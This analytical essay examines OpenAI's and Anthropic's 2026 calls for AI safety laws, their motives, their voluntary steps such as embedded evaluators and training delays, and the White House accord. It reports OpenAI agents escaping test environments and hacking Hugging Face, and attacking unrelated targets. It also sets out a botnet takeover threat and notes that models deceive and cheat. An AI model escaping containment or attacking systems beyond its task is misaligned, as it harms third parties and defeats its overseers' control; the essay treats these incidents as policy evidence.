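On September 9, 2026, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane, called for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation" and asked Congress to act before it adjourned. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) asked for common requirements for testing and independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity, clear rules on reporting incidents, better national preparedness, and shared measures of progress toward recursive self-improvement.

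The request for evaluation before release comes from the June blueprint, which Lehane cited as OpenAI's plan for a federal law. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists "mandatory alignment-evaluation gates before deployment" among the demands. In the post, however, Lehane describes such a gate as a step OpenAI had introduced for its own model, Astra, before wider use inside the company.

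Some of Lehane's requests were new. He wanted the law to require developers to monitor their models for misalignment, which he defined as a model pursuing a goal in ways that violate human intent or set boundaries. If a model broke through another organization's security during testing and reached its protected systems, the developer would have to notify that organization promptly in writing. He also asked governments to agree on when development should slow or stop.

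Lehane would apply the main safety requirements only to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" with the most capable systems. Start-ups, small developers and most open models, which anyone can download and modify, would be exempt. These exemptions count in OpenAI's favor, just as the exceptions Facebook proposed for smaller companies count in Facebook's.

OpenAI also endorsed four California bills that day. By Lehane's description, they affect the company quite differently:

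| Bill | What it does | Who has the main duties |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | Sets up a process for designating independent organizations to assess AI risks | The state and the assessors |
| AB 1405 | Sets registration, independence and transparency rules for AI auditors | Auditors |
| SB 1119 | Requires age checks, risk assessments, audits and parental controls for companion chatbots used by minors | Chatbot companies |
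| AB 1864 | Requires gene-synthesis companies to screen orders by federal standards | Gene-synthesis companies and equipment makers |

Only SB 1119 clearly places new duties on a product like ChatGPT, and Lehane pointed out that OpenAI already had many protections for teenagers. OpenAI gave up little by supporting the other three, though they may be good laws, and the first two would help increase the supply of assessors that a stricter federal system would need.

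OpenAI also endorsed the four bills late, after all of them had passed the legislature. Lehane described them as on their way to Newsom, while Stanciuc reported that the governor had signed two of them the day before. OpenAI could still have helped to avert a veto of the others, a real risk given that Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, but it was no longer putting its reputation behind bills that might not pass the legislature.

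Lehane admitted that OpenAI had not endorsed some of the four bills in the past, and said it had reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities. He noted that OpenAI would still prefer the federal government to require the assessments in SB 813. In its statement of principles, OpenAI promises to be open about "when, how, and why" those principles change. Lehane gave a reason for the change in position but did not say which bills it applied to.

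He also listed SB 53 among the laws OpenAI has supported. OpenAI did not endorse the bill before Newsom signed it, and Stanciuc describes it as a law the company originally opposed and later tried to toughen. The later effort is to OpenAI's credit, because a company that only wanted to look cooperative could have just complied with the law as written.

### The memo of November 30

OpenAI moved from asking for tests and audits to proposing a limit on AI's intelligence in *People must remain in control of the future*, a memo by Altman and Brockman dated November 30, 2026. The memo argues that AI should increase people's power over their own lives, and that this is a reason both to keep building it and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman and Brockman wrote that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it was far beyond human understanding,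 according to VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI leaders beg*.

The memo's first principle is that developers should observe shared limits on how far AI's abilities exceed people's, and that those limits would rise over time. The second is that a developer should have to show that its safeguards are adequate before passing each threshold. Altman added, in a statement quoted in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026), that the limits could rise as human capabilities and confidence in safety measures grew.

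To measure progress, OpenAI suggests perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed this a week earlier, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported. A model reads a passage and gives a probability to each possible next token, meaning a word or part of a word. If it gave probabilities p₁, p₂, … p_N to the N tokens that actually came next, then

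perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

Suppose the model gave the four tokens in a short phrase probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. The model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would be a value that developers agreed not to go below.

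Perplexity takes little compute to measure and changes smoothly as models improve, so it could be used to tell when a model is approaching a threshold. But developers would all have to use the same text, adjust for the different ways they divide it into tokens, and keep it out of their training data, because a model that has memorized a passage predicts it very well. Further training and better tools can also make a model much more capable at practical tasks without lowering its perplexity. Models passed people at predicting the next token years ago, so perplexity alone cannot show how far a model is ahead of people in general.

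Altman and Brockman seem to accept that the number is not enough, since they want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they do not say where that threshold should be, who would check that developers comply, or what would happen to a developer that did not. The education technologist Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, thought the memo was a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

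That criticism is too harsh on the second principle, because a duty to prove safeguards before going further would be a serious constraint if enforced. It is fair on the first, because a limit that has no starting value and rises as the people setting it become more confident does not yet rule anything out. OpenAI could have announced a threshold for its own models without waiting for its competitors, and the memo would have been more convincing if it had.

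The memo is also a weaker call for regulation than the September post. Altman and Brockman describe a commitment that every leading developer should be willing to make, and leave society to decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, published an essay the same day arguing that only a law could make every company comply.

### Why OpenAI changed its position

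OpenAI explains its call for mandatory rules by pointing to new evidence about the technology. According to Kanchwala, in *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, Lehane cited AI agents that could do research tasks that would take skilled people several days, and Pachocki expects rapid breakthroughs in training as early as 2027. Shah (2026), in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, linked the September request to incidents in which agents from OpenAI and other developers got into outside systems during testing. In one of them, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Forkast thought this had accelerated OpenAI's turn toward regulation.

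The content of the request supports this. A duty to notify organizations whose systems a model has broken into closely fits the Hugging Face incident, and a company would be unlikely to invent it for public relations. OpenAI also says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped a training environment, "at a real competitive cost" (quoted by Constantin). If the cost was as large as OpenAI suggests, the pause is better evidence of concern than either the post or the memo. VandeHei and Allen write that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly believe their strongest internal models can no longer be safely released.

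But the incidents can't fully explain the September request, because most of it was already in the June blueprint. Evidence of danger also doesn't explain why Altman asked for much less regulation in May 2025 than in May 2023, when AI was less capable.

Politics explains the dip better. In 2023 senators from both parties wanted an agency to regulate AI, and Altman proposed one. In 2025 the government wanted to beat China, and he warned against slowing down. By September 2026 Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating over a safety bill, and OpenAI was lobbying Congress publicly and privately to act, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Each time, OpenAI asked for something close to what the people in power were receptive to. This may be ordinary prudence, since asking a hostile Congress to require licenses would have achieved nothing. But if OpenAI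 stood by its 2023 judgment, it could have repeated it in 2025 instead of calling an approval requirement disastrous.

The most consistent part of OpenAI's position has been its wish for a federal law to replace state laws. Kwon made this argument against SB 1047, the 2025 submission asked for relief from state bills, Niedermeyer repeated the argument in April 2026, and the blueprint includes preemption. As more states passed laws, a federal statute that replaced them became more valuable to the company, even if it imposed real duties. The September endorsements are harder to explain this way. OpenAI calls its strategy "reverse federalism", in which states adopt similar rules that Congress then turns into national law. That could be a way to limit what states do, but the company also tried to make SB 53 stricter, which was unnecessary if it only wanted uniform rules.

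Competition could have led OpenAI to seek rules that burden smaller developers or rules that bind its equals. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture" because large developers can absorb fixed costs that others cannot. The exemptions Lehane asked for weaken the same charge against OpenAI. The company has more reason to worry about its equals, and it argues for shared rules so that cautious developers do not fall behind. Its September pause would have put it at less of a disadvantage if a law had made its rivals pause too.

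Liability is the hardest motive to assess, because the company says little about it. OpenAI and Altman are defendants in lawsuits alleging negligence and wrongful death, according to Fortune (2026). The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) reports that the company is also preparing to go public. Investors dislike risks they cannot price. A company that followed a detailed federal standard could tell a jury that it had taken reasonable care. The April testimony shows that OpenAI wanted this kind of protection, but Lehane did not ask for it in September.

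New evidence probably accounts for what OpenAI added in September, and the political climate for when it has been willing to ask for binding rules at all. The wish for one national law runs through both. Its response to the next concrete bill would help to separate these motives, because each predicts something different:

| Explanation | What OpenAI would do about the next bill |
|---|---|
| New evidence of danger | Support it even if regulators could stop a release, and keep supporting it after public attention fades |
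| Political climate | Support whatever congressional leaders and the White House are ready to pass, and ask for less if they lose interest |
| Pressure from state laws | Support it if it overrides state laws; oppose it or stay silent if states can still go further |
| Advantage over smaller rivals | Press for duties that reach small developers and open models |
| Fear of losing ground to other large developers | Accept costly duties if they bind every leading developer equally |
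| Liability | Ask for compliance to count as a defense in court, and resist new rights to sue |

Nearly every explanation of OpenAI's position predicts that it would support a bill copied from the June blueprint, so its support would reveal little. Its response to a bill that let CAISI hold back an unsafe model and left state laws in force would be much more informative. Lehane wrote that OpenAI expects to support legislation that "materially raises the safety bar", even where it would have designed the law differently. This bill would fit that description, but it would deny the company control over its releases and a single national law, the two things it has protected most consistently since 2025.

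## Anthropic: support for AI laws and its own voluntary steps

On November 30, 2026, the day of OpenAI's memo, its rival Anthropic asked Congress for a law that would let the government block an unsafe model and let states pass stricter rules of their own. OpenAI's June blueprint had ruled out both. Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, in 2021. In 2024, however, the company had helped persuade California legislators to narrow a safety bill, and in February 2026 it had dropped a promise to stop training models if its safety measures fell behind.

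### Bills and donations, 2023 to early 2026

Amodei testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in July 2023, two months after Altman. He warned that within two or three years AI could enable many more people to carry out biological attacks. He proposed requiring new models to pass safety tests before release, including tests by outside organizations and government security experts, and asked Congress to fund research on how to test models well. No bill would have created such a system, so his testimony, like Altman's, committed his company to very little.

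Anthropic had to be more specific about SB 1047, the California bill that OpenAI opposed in 2024. In July the company wrote to legislators that it would support the bill only if they amended it. It mainly objected that the state could sue a developer over poor precautions before any disaster had happened. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked best, so the law should hold developers responsible for actual catastrophes. Courts could then consider how good a company's safety plan was when deciding whether it had taken reasonable care. Anthropic also wanted to remove a new state agency from the bill.

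Legislators made several of these changes in August. Amodei then wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added that Anthropic was not certain. The company never formally endorsed the bill, and Newsom vetoed it. Anthropic still helped the bill more than OpenAI did, because a developer that says it can accept a law weakens the argument that the law will drive developers out of the state. But Anthropic had used the prospect of its support to obtain a milder bill, and its hedged letter put little pressure on Newsom to sign.

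In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on states enforcing AI laws. Amodei attacked the ban in The New York Times that June and proposed a national transparency standard instead. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill. Anthropic had opposed the kind of relief from state laws that OpenAI had requested, even though that relief would probably have lowered Anthropic's own costs too.

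Anthropic endorsed SB 53, California's narrower law, in September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. The timing counts in its favor, since OpenAI supported the law only afterwards. But complying with SB 53 required few changes from Anthropic, which already published a safety framework and the results of its safety tests. Anthropic later supported similar laws in New York and Illinois.

The company also began to spend money on elections. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates of both parties who favor AI safeguards. The group opposes Leading the Future, the super PAC that Brockman helped to fund. Anthropic's donation gave legislators some reason to expect that sponsoring an AI bill would win them allies as well as enemies. The donation is only moderately good evidence that Anthropic acted on principle, because the money could also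 buy it influence over which rules passed.

### From transparency to a power to block

In June 2026, Amodei explained the company's earlier caution in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wrote that nobody could tell in 2023 and 2024 exactly what form the dangers would take or how best to test for them, so a detailed law might have imposed pointless duties and missed the real risks. Disclosure rules, he argued, would produce the evidence for a better law later. This explanation matches what Anthropic said about SB 1047, but it is harder to reconcile with Amodei's Senate testimony, in which he had asked for mandatory tests when there was even less evidence.

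By June he thought the evidence existed, mainly because Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had shown that AI could seriously threaten cybersecurity. He now wanted rules like the Federal Aviation Administration's for aircraft. Outside testers would examine every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a model's release if the tests revealed an unacceptable risk. This power would cover only those four dangers, with safeguards against political favoritism.

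Anthropic now proposed that officials act before a model reached the public. This reversed its position on the issue that had mattered most to it in 2024, when it objected to enforcement before any harm occurred.

Anthropic also suggested in June that countries might need "a global coordination mechanism", loosely modeled on treaties limiting nuclear missiles, to slow or pause AI development. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he did not think this was a genuine call to slow down.

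In September, Amodei called for a slowdown more directly in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because models were helping to build their successors. He was also alarmed that, in the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

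He proposed three steps. First, AI companies would admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with continuing access like that of employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where this raised legal problems. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step.

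Amodei had not supported a slowdown in 2023, because he thought researchers could have learned little from the weak models of the time. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study those failures directly. He believed an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger.

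| Date | What Anthropic or Amodei asked for | Could the government stop a model? |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Safety tests before release | Yes, if the model failed |
| July 2024 | Liability for catastrophes, with less enforcement beforehand | Generally not |
| 2025 | Published safety plans and incident reports | No |
| June 2026 | Outside tests for four dangers | Yes, before or after release |
| November 2026 | The five principles of Part 2 | Yes, including during training and internal use |

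### The five principles of November 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei outlined a five-part federal law. According to Parekh (2026) in the technology newsletter *AI*, the law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

**Risk assessment.** A company would have to assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally. It would also have to disclose serious incidents. Anthropic had previously focused on models that companies sell. The change matters because a model can escape or be stolen before any customer has used it.

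**Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outside organizations would test frontier models. Officials could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable, but only through a defined procedure, to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, the forecaster Eli Lifland (2026) supports this power but expects disputes over its use because the science of measuring these risks is immature.

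Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators, who would judge whether its safety practices were adequate and check that the practices worked as the company described.

Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds the next without human involvement or understanding. Companies already use AI for routine parts of the work, such as writing code to filter data, so a law has to specify what it restricts. He proposes that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and that a qualified agency be able to lengthen the wait substantially.

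Suppose a company finishes such a model on March 1 and the wait is 90 days. The company could use it for safety research immediately, but could not use it to help build a more capable successor until May 30. Meanwhile, its researchers could keep working with the previous model, so progress would slow but not stop. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimates that the rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. These are the middle values of very uncertain forecasts, and they generously assume that the wait would apply to every small improvement. If it applied only to significant improvements, a company could make a series of small upgrades and argue that none of them was significant.

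The government could slow frontier AI development by limiting the computing power that companies use for AI research, or by blocking models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Amodei is open to both but prefers the second because it rewards companies for making their models safer. Lifland prefers the limit on computing power. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge whether a safeguard is good enough, but a limit on chips would slow careful and careless companies equally.

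Amodei also addressed the two legal protections that AI companies have most often requested. He wrote that a federal law should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling", so states could go further in most areas (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He also held that compliance should not shield a company from lawsuits over harm caused by its lack of reasonable care. Both positions would leave Anthropic exposed to costs that OpenAI's blueprint would have reduced or left open to negotiation.

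### What Anthropic did without a law

Anthropic began embedding outside evaluators within weeks of Amodei's September essay. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Six METR employees received equipment from Anthropic and space in its offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and the consulting firm Accenture.

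METR soon disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it accepted that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for automated research. METR also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). These findings are good evidence that the evaluators can reach their own conclusions.

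METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers cannot check much of the report's reasoning. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out information that could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions freely and explain which of them depended on redacted material. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR on important points, which is still better than having to trust Anthropic.

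The arrangement with Accenture raises the separate problem of financial dependence. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in the capacity to evaluate AI, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic pays Accenture for its work and has acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). Under Anthropic's own criteria for independence, evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but the team that does this work may still want to keep the contract.

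Amodei announced several delays in November, and some press reports conflated them. Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests, were not good enough. It also limited its employees' use of one model while it improved its monitoring. Separately, it moved the start of pretraining for its next generation of models from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic will use the six weeks to protect the model's weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy it, and to work on alignment. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay and that he would extend it if the company had not made enough progress.

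He called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. In Lifland's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers can keep running experiments during the six weeks and start in January with better methods. The delay could therefore reduce the company's lead while giving society hardly any extra time.

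Anthropic also adopted a short version of the proposed speed limit. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research on making future models more capable. Lifland estimates that doing this throughout the period of rapid automation would postpone the two milestones by about two and four weeks. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) objected that Amodei would not adopt the 60-to-90-day wait alone. Häggström calculated that even if all progress stopped during each wait, 14-day waits over six more generations of models would add only 84 days (6 × 14). Waits of 90 days would add 540 days, about a year and a half.

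Anthropic moved dozens of technical employees from building models to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 others, including some of its most senior researchers. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the problems were.

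| Step | Cost to Anthropic | What outsiders can check | How easily Anthropic can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Large investment and some loss of secrecy | METR's conclusions, but not all of the evidence | Easily in law, though withdrawing access would be embarrassing |
| Paused releases | Lost or postponed sales | Whether a model is on sale, but not whether the classifiers are ready | Whenever it decides they are good enough |
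| Six-week pretraining delay | Part of its lead over competitors | Little, unless the evaluators report on it | It can start in January, but cannot recover the lost weeks |
| 14-day wait | Small | Little, unless the evaluators report on it | Easily; Amodei calls it an experiment |
| Staff moved to safety work | Slower work on new models | Very little | Fairly easily, by moving people back |

The evaluators are important because no one else outside Anthropic could tell whether it keeps most of its other promises.

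### The weaker safety policy and the share offering

Anthropic has had a public safety policy since September 2023. The policy originally committed the company to pause training or hold back a model if its safeguards were not strong enough for the model's abilities. In May 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for that model so that it no longer covered theft by employees with access to the systems that process a model's weights. Protecting weights became one of the main reasons for the delay in November 2026.

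Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to stop unilaterally and promised to be open about risks and to match its competitors' safety efforts. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that stopping while others continued "wouldn't actually help anyone". Anthropic called the change a pragmatic response to politics and competition, but Fortune (2026) concluded that it left the company much less constrained by its own rules.

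Kaplan's argument was reasonable, since the danger remains if only the careful companies stop. But Anthropic's competitors were already racing when it made the original promise, so it should have foreseen the problem. The episode also supports Amodei's case for legislation, because a company that can rewrite its own policy cannot give much assurance about what it will do under pressure.

The delays of autumn 2026 partly restored what Anthropic had given up, but Anthropic now chooses when to stop and for how long. The original policy would have required it to stop if its safeguards were inadequate.

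Anthropic kept expanding during this period. It raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, and its shares began trading on November 19, eleven days before Amodei announced the six-week delay. On the day of the announcement they rose 15.9%, to $106.45. The offering price had been $83. The rise makes the delay look less like a financial sacrifice, although a single day's trading cannot show that the delay was profitable, because investors may have been reacting to other news. If investors reward a company for appearing cautious, it has a financial reason to appear that way even if it is not.

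Anthropic may also have made the announcement to repair relations with former supporters. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company. On Anthropic's first day of trading, more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, and one speaker had resigned from the company over safety.

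### Whether caution spreads

Amodei defends Anthropic's strategy with a theory he calls the "race to the top", in which a leading company adopts a responsible practice and competition pushes the others to copy it. His main example is recruitment. When candidates choose Anthropic because of some practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then "become much more interested" in it. Customers and journalists can have a similar effect. He admits that the theory involves a conflict, because a company has more influence when it is ahead, but getting ahead speeds up the whole field.

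Embedded evaluators fit the theory fairly well. Anthropic committed to them in September, and in the White House accord that month other companies also pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. But the pledge followed a summer of alarming incidents and growing political pressure, so Anthropic's example may not have been the main cause. The industry's retreat from its safety pledges counts against the theory, as does Anthropic's change of policy in February, which the company justified by pointing to competitors that had not slowed down. Competition seems to spread practices more readily when they place less of a burden on companies.

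Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter about AI, accepts in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the recruiting effect is real, but thinks the harm outweighs it. He argues that Anthropic leads its competitors into two races at once, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. He considers the best current practices "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence, so he thinks competing to match them would still end badly. He also argues that Amodei weakens the case for trying to stay ahead by conceding that a company can spread good practices without being in the lead, although less effectively.

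Amodei replies to this kind of criticism that stopping is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits. He believes that careful choices can make the risks very small, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this belief without arguing for it. Much of their disagreement depends on whether careful engineering can make superintelligence safe. If it can, a leading company that spreads good methods may well do more good than harm, but otherwise the extra speed is hard to justify.

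Mowshowitz and Amodei agree on more of the proposed law than this suggests. Mowshowitz strongly supports Amodei's positions on state laws and liability, and he favors three bills that Amodei backs to tighten controls on advanced chips. He is more skeptical than Amodei of Anthropic's claim that it has often given up revenue for its mission, and thinks the company sometimes does the right thing at a cost and sometimes does not.

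Dave Karpf, a political communication scholar at George Washington University, wrote *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) in response to the September essay. He thinks Amodei sincerely worries about AI but that this worry "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", and he points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share offering. He believes Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company will revise them whenever they get in its way. David Sacks had made a related charge of regulatory capture.

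Karpf is particularly skeptical of the evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but Karpf answered that supervision works in banking because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He also asked who would pay the evaluators. If they earn far less than the engineers beside them, he expects the best to take jobs at Anthropic and the rest to be less capable than its staff. If they earn similar salaries from the same investors, he argues, they will not be independent.

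Amodei's November essay answers some of this. He asked for mandatory evaluators at every frontier company and for government to have the power to block models, so it is hard to argue that he wants the industry to regulate itself. METR's public disagreement with Anthropic also shows that an evaluator can be useful before a law exists. But Karpf's question about pay remains, and Anthropic can still withdraw METR's access or redact its evidence.

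His claim that every proposal benefits Anthropic is partly right. A law requiring evaluators would cost competitors more than Anthropic, which already has them, and stricter chip controls would hurt its Chinese rivals. But Anthropic gains no such advantage from leaving states free to regulate or keeping companies open to lawsuits. A long wait before using a new model for research could hurt the leading developer most, because others would have time to catch up.

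Karpf's prediction that Anthropic will revise inconvenient commitments has more support, because the company did so in February. The six-week delay does not refute him, since Anthropic announced it just after raising $81 billion. The company would face a harder choice in January if METR judged its safeguards inadequate while a competitor was about to overtake it, and under its current arrangements it could start training anyway.

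## How governments and critics answered the AI companies in autumn 2026

DuPont's main competitors took months to follow its 1988 call for an end to CFCs, but the AI companies followed one another much faster. Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12, 2026, three days after OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory rules. Sam Altman agreed with him within hours, according to VandeHei and Allen, and Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the direction he proposed.

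The federal government answered with a voluntary accord. Congress had passed no law by early December, and only states had written binding rules. Some critics thought the companies' proposals would crush small developers, while others thought they would exempt large ones from laws everyone else must obey.

### Congress in September

The companies agreed that the government should regulate them, but disagreed on a bill. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reported that OpenAI was the strongest supporter of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. Anthropic was skeptical, along with Democrats and AI safety groups, who feared that the talks would let the industry police itself. In the House, Speaker Mike Johnson preferred to speak of a "partnership" with the companies.

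The Senate negotiators seem to have had a fairly strict law in mind. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a draft that would place a duty of care on AI companies (a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions), let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. A government veto would be far from self-policing, but the skeptics may have expected the companies to write the standards a model had to meet, or expected the veto to be dropped before a vote.

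OpenAI's June blueprint would have given the government no power to stop a release. If the company backed the talks knowing that the draft included such a power, it was conceding a position it had defended since 2025. But the draft also offered a single national law, the policy OpenAI had wanted longest, and supporting negotiations committed the company to much less than supporting a finished bill would have.

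A House draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group complained that it did too little about advanced AI. Senator John Kennedy prepared a bill for an AI "kill switch", but Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that senators did not expect it or its rivals to advance. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who had a rival safety bill, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Bernie Sanders went furthest, proposing a permanent ban on superintelligence and a Cabinet-level department to police the industry, according to Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils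 bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) attributed the lack of action to "political intransigence". That description fits the White House, which did not want new rules. Congress failed to act at least partly because its members wanted different laws, from a light national standard to an outright ban, and the companies' appeals did little to help them choose.

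On September 29 the bipartisan talks stalled. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether the negotiators could even introduce a bill before the November elections. The same day Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which would have made safety reviews mandatory, by unanimous consent. Unanimous consent skips the usual debate and vote, but it fails if a single senator objects. Ted Cruz, who had been a negotiator in the bipartisan talks, objected.

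The Senate had therefore not voted the bill down. Nobody knows how many senators would have supported it, and senators often make requests like Warner's mainly to make an opponent object in public. Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that Warner would keep trying but expected Congress to stay away until after the elections.

### The White House accord

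President Trump and the heads of the AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence at the White House that Tuesday. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for artificial intelligence, and in an executive order he signed the same day, Trump told federal agencies to use it. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

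The accord fills two pages, one of them taken up by signatures. Each company that trains or deploys frontier models promises four layers of control and audit:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use, with attention to cyberattacks and to biological and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking into other systems;
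- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and sees that the company fixes any problems;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator, who assesses the controls again;
- an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The arrangement resembles financial reporting at a listed company, where managers keep the accounts, internal auditors check them, an outside firm checks them again and a board committee supervises. But a financial auditor compares the accounts with standards the company did not write and publishes an opinion, and managers who falsify accounts can go to prison.

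Under the accord, the outside evaluator judges whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what the controls are intended to do. Suppose a company's policy is to review one in every thousand of its agents' sessions for signs of hacking. An evaluator who found that the company did so would have to report that the control was operating as intended, even if catching most of the hacking would require reviewing one in ten.

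None of the four layers requires a company to publish its results or send them to the government. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), and a company that ignores it faces no penalty.

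Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that he also compared it to "a constitution". The comparison is poor, because courts can enforce a constitution against the people it restrains. "Morally binding" is easier to defend, because breaking a promise made in public beside the president would be embarrassing, and CSET counts such commitments as a real signal. But a breach is embarrassing only if others hear about it. The reports go to the company's own board, so outsiders would probably learn of a breach through a leak, an accident, or an evaluator who was free to publish, as METR partly is at Anthropic. The accord's wording is also loose, so it would be hard to prove that a company's controls had stopped being "robust".

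The range of companies that signed is another reason to discount the signatures. Anthropic had asked in June for the government to have the power to block models, while Meta had spent tens of millions of dollars on political groups, mainly to limit state AI rules. Both could sign because signing required so little of them. Similarly, in the signaling model, the sincere company and the bluffer both call for a law that will probably never pass.

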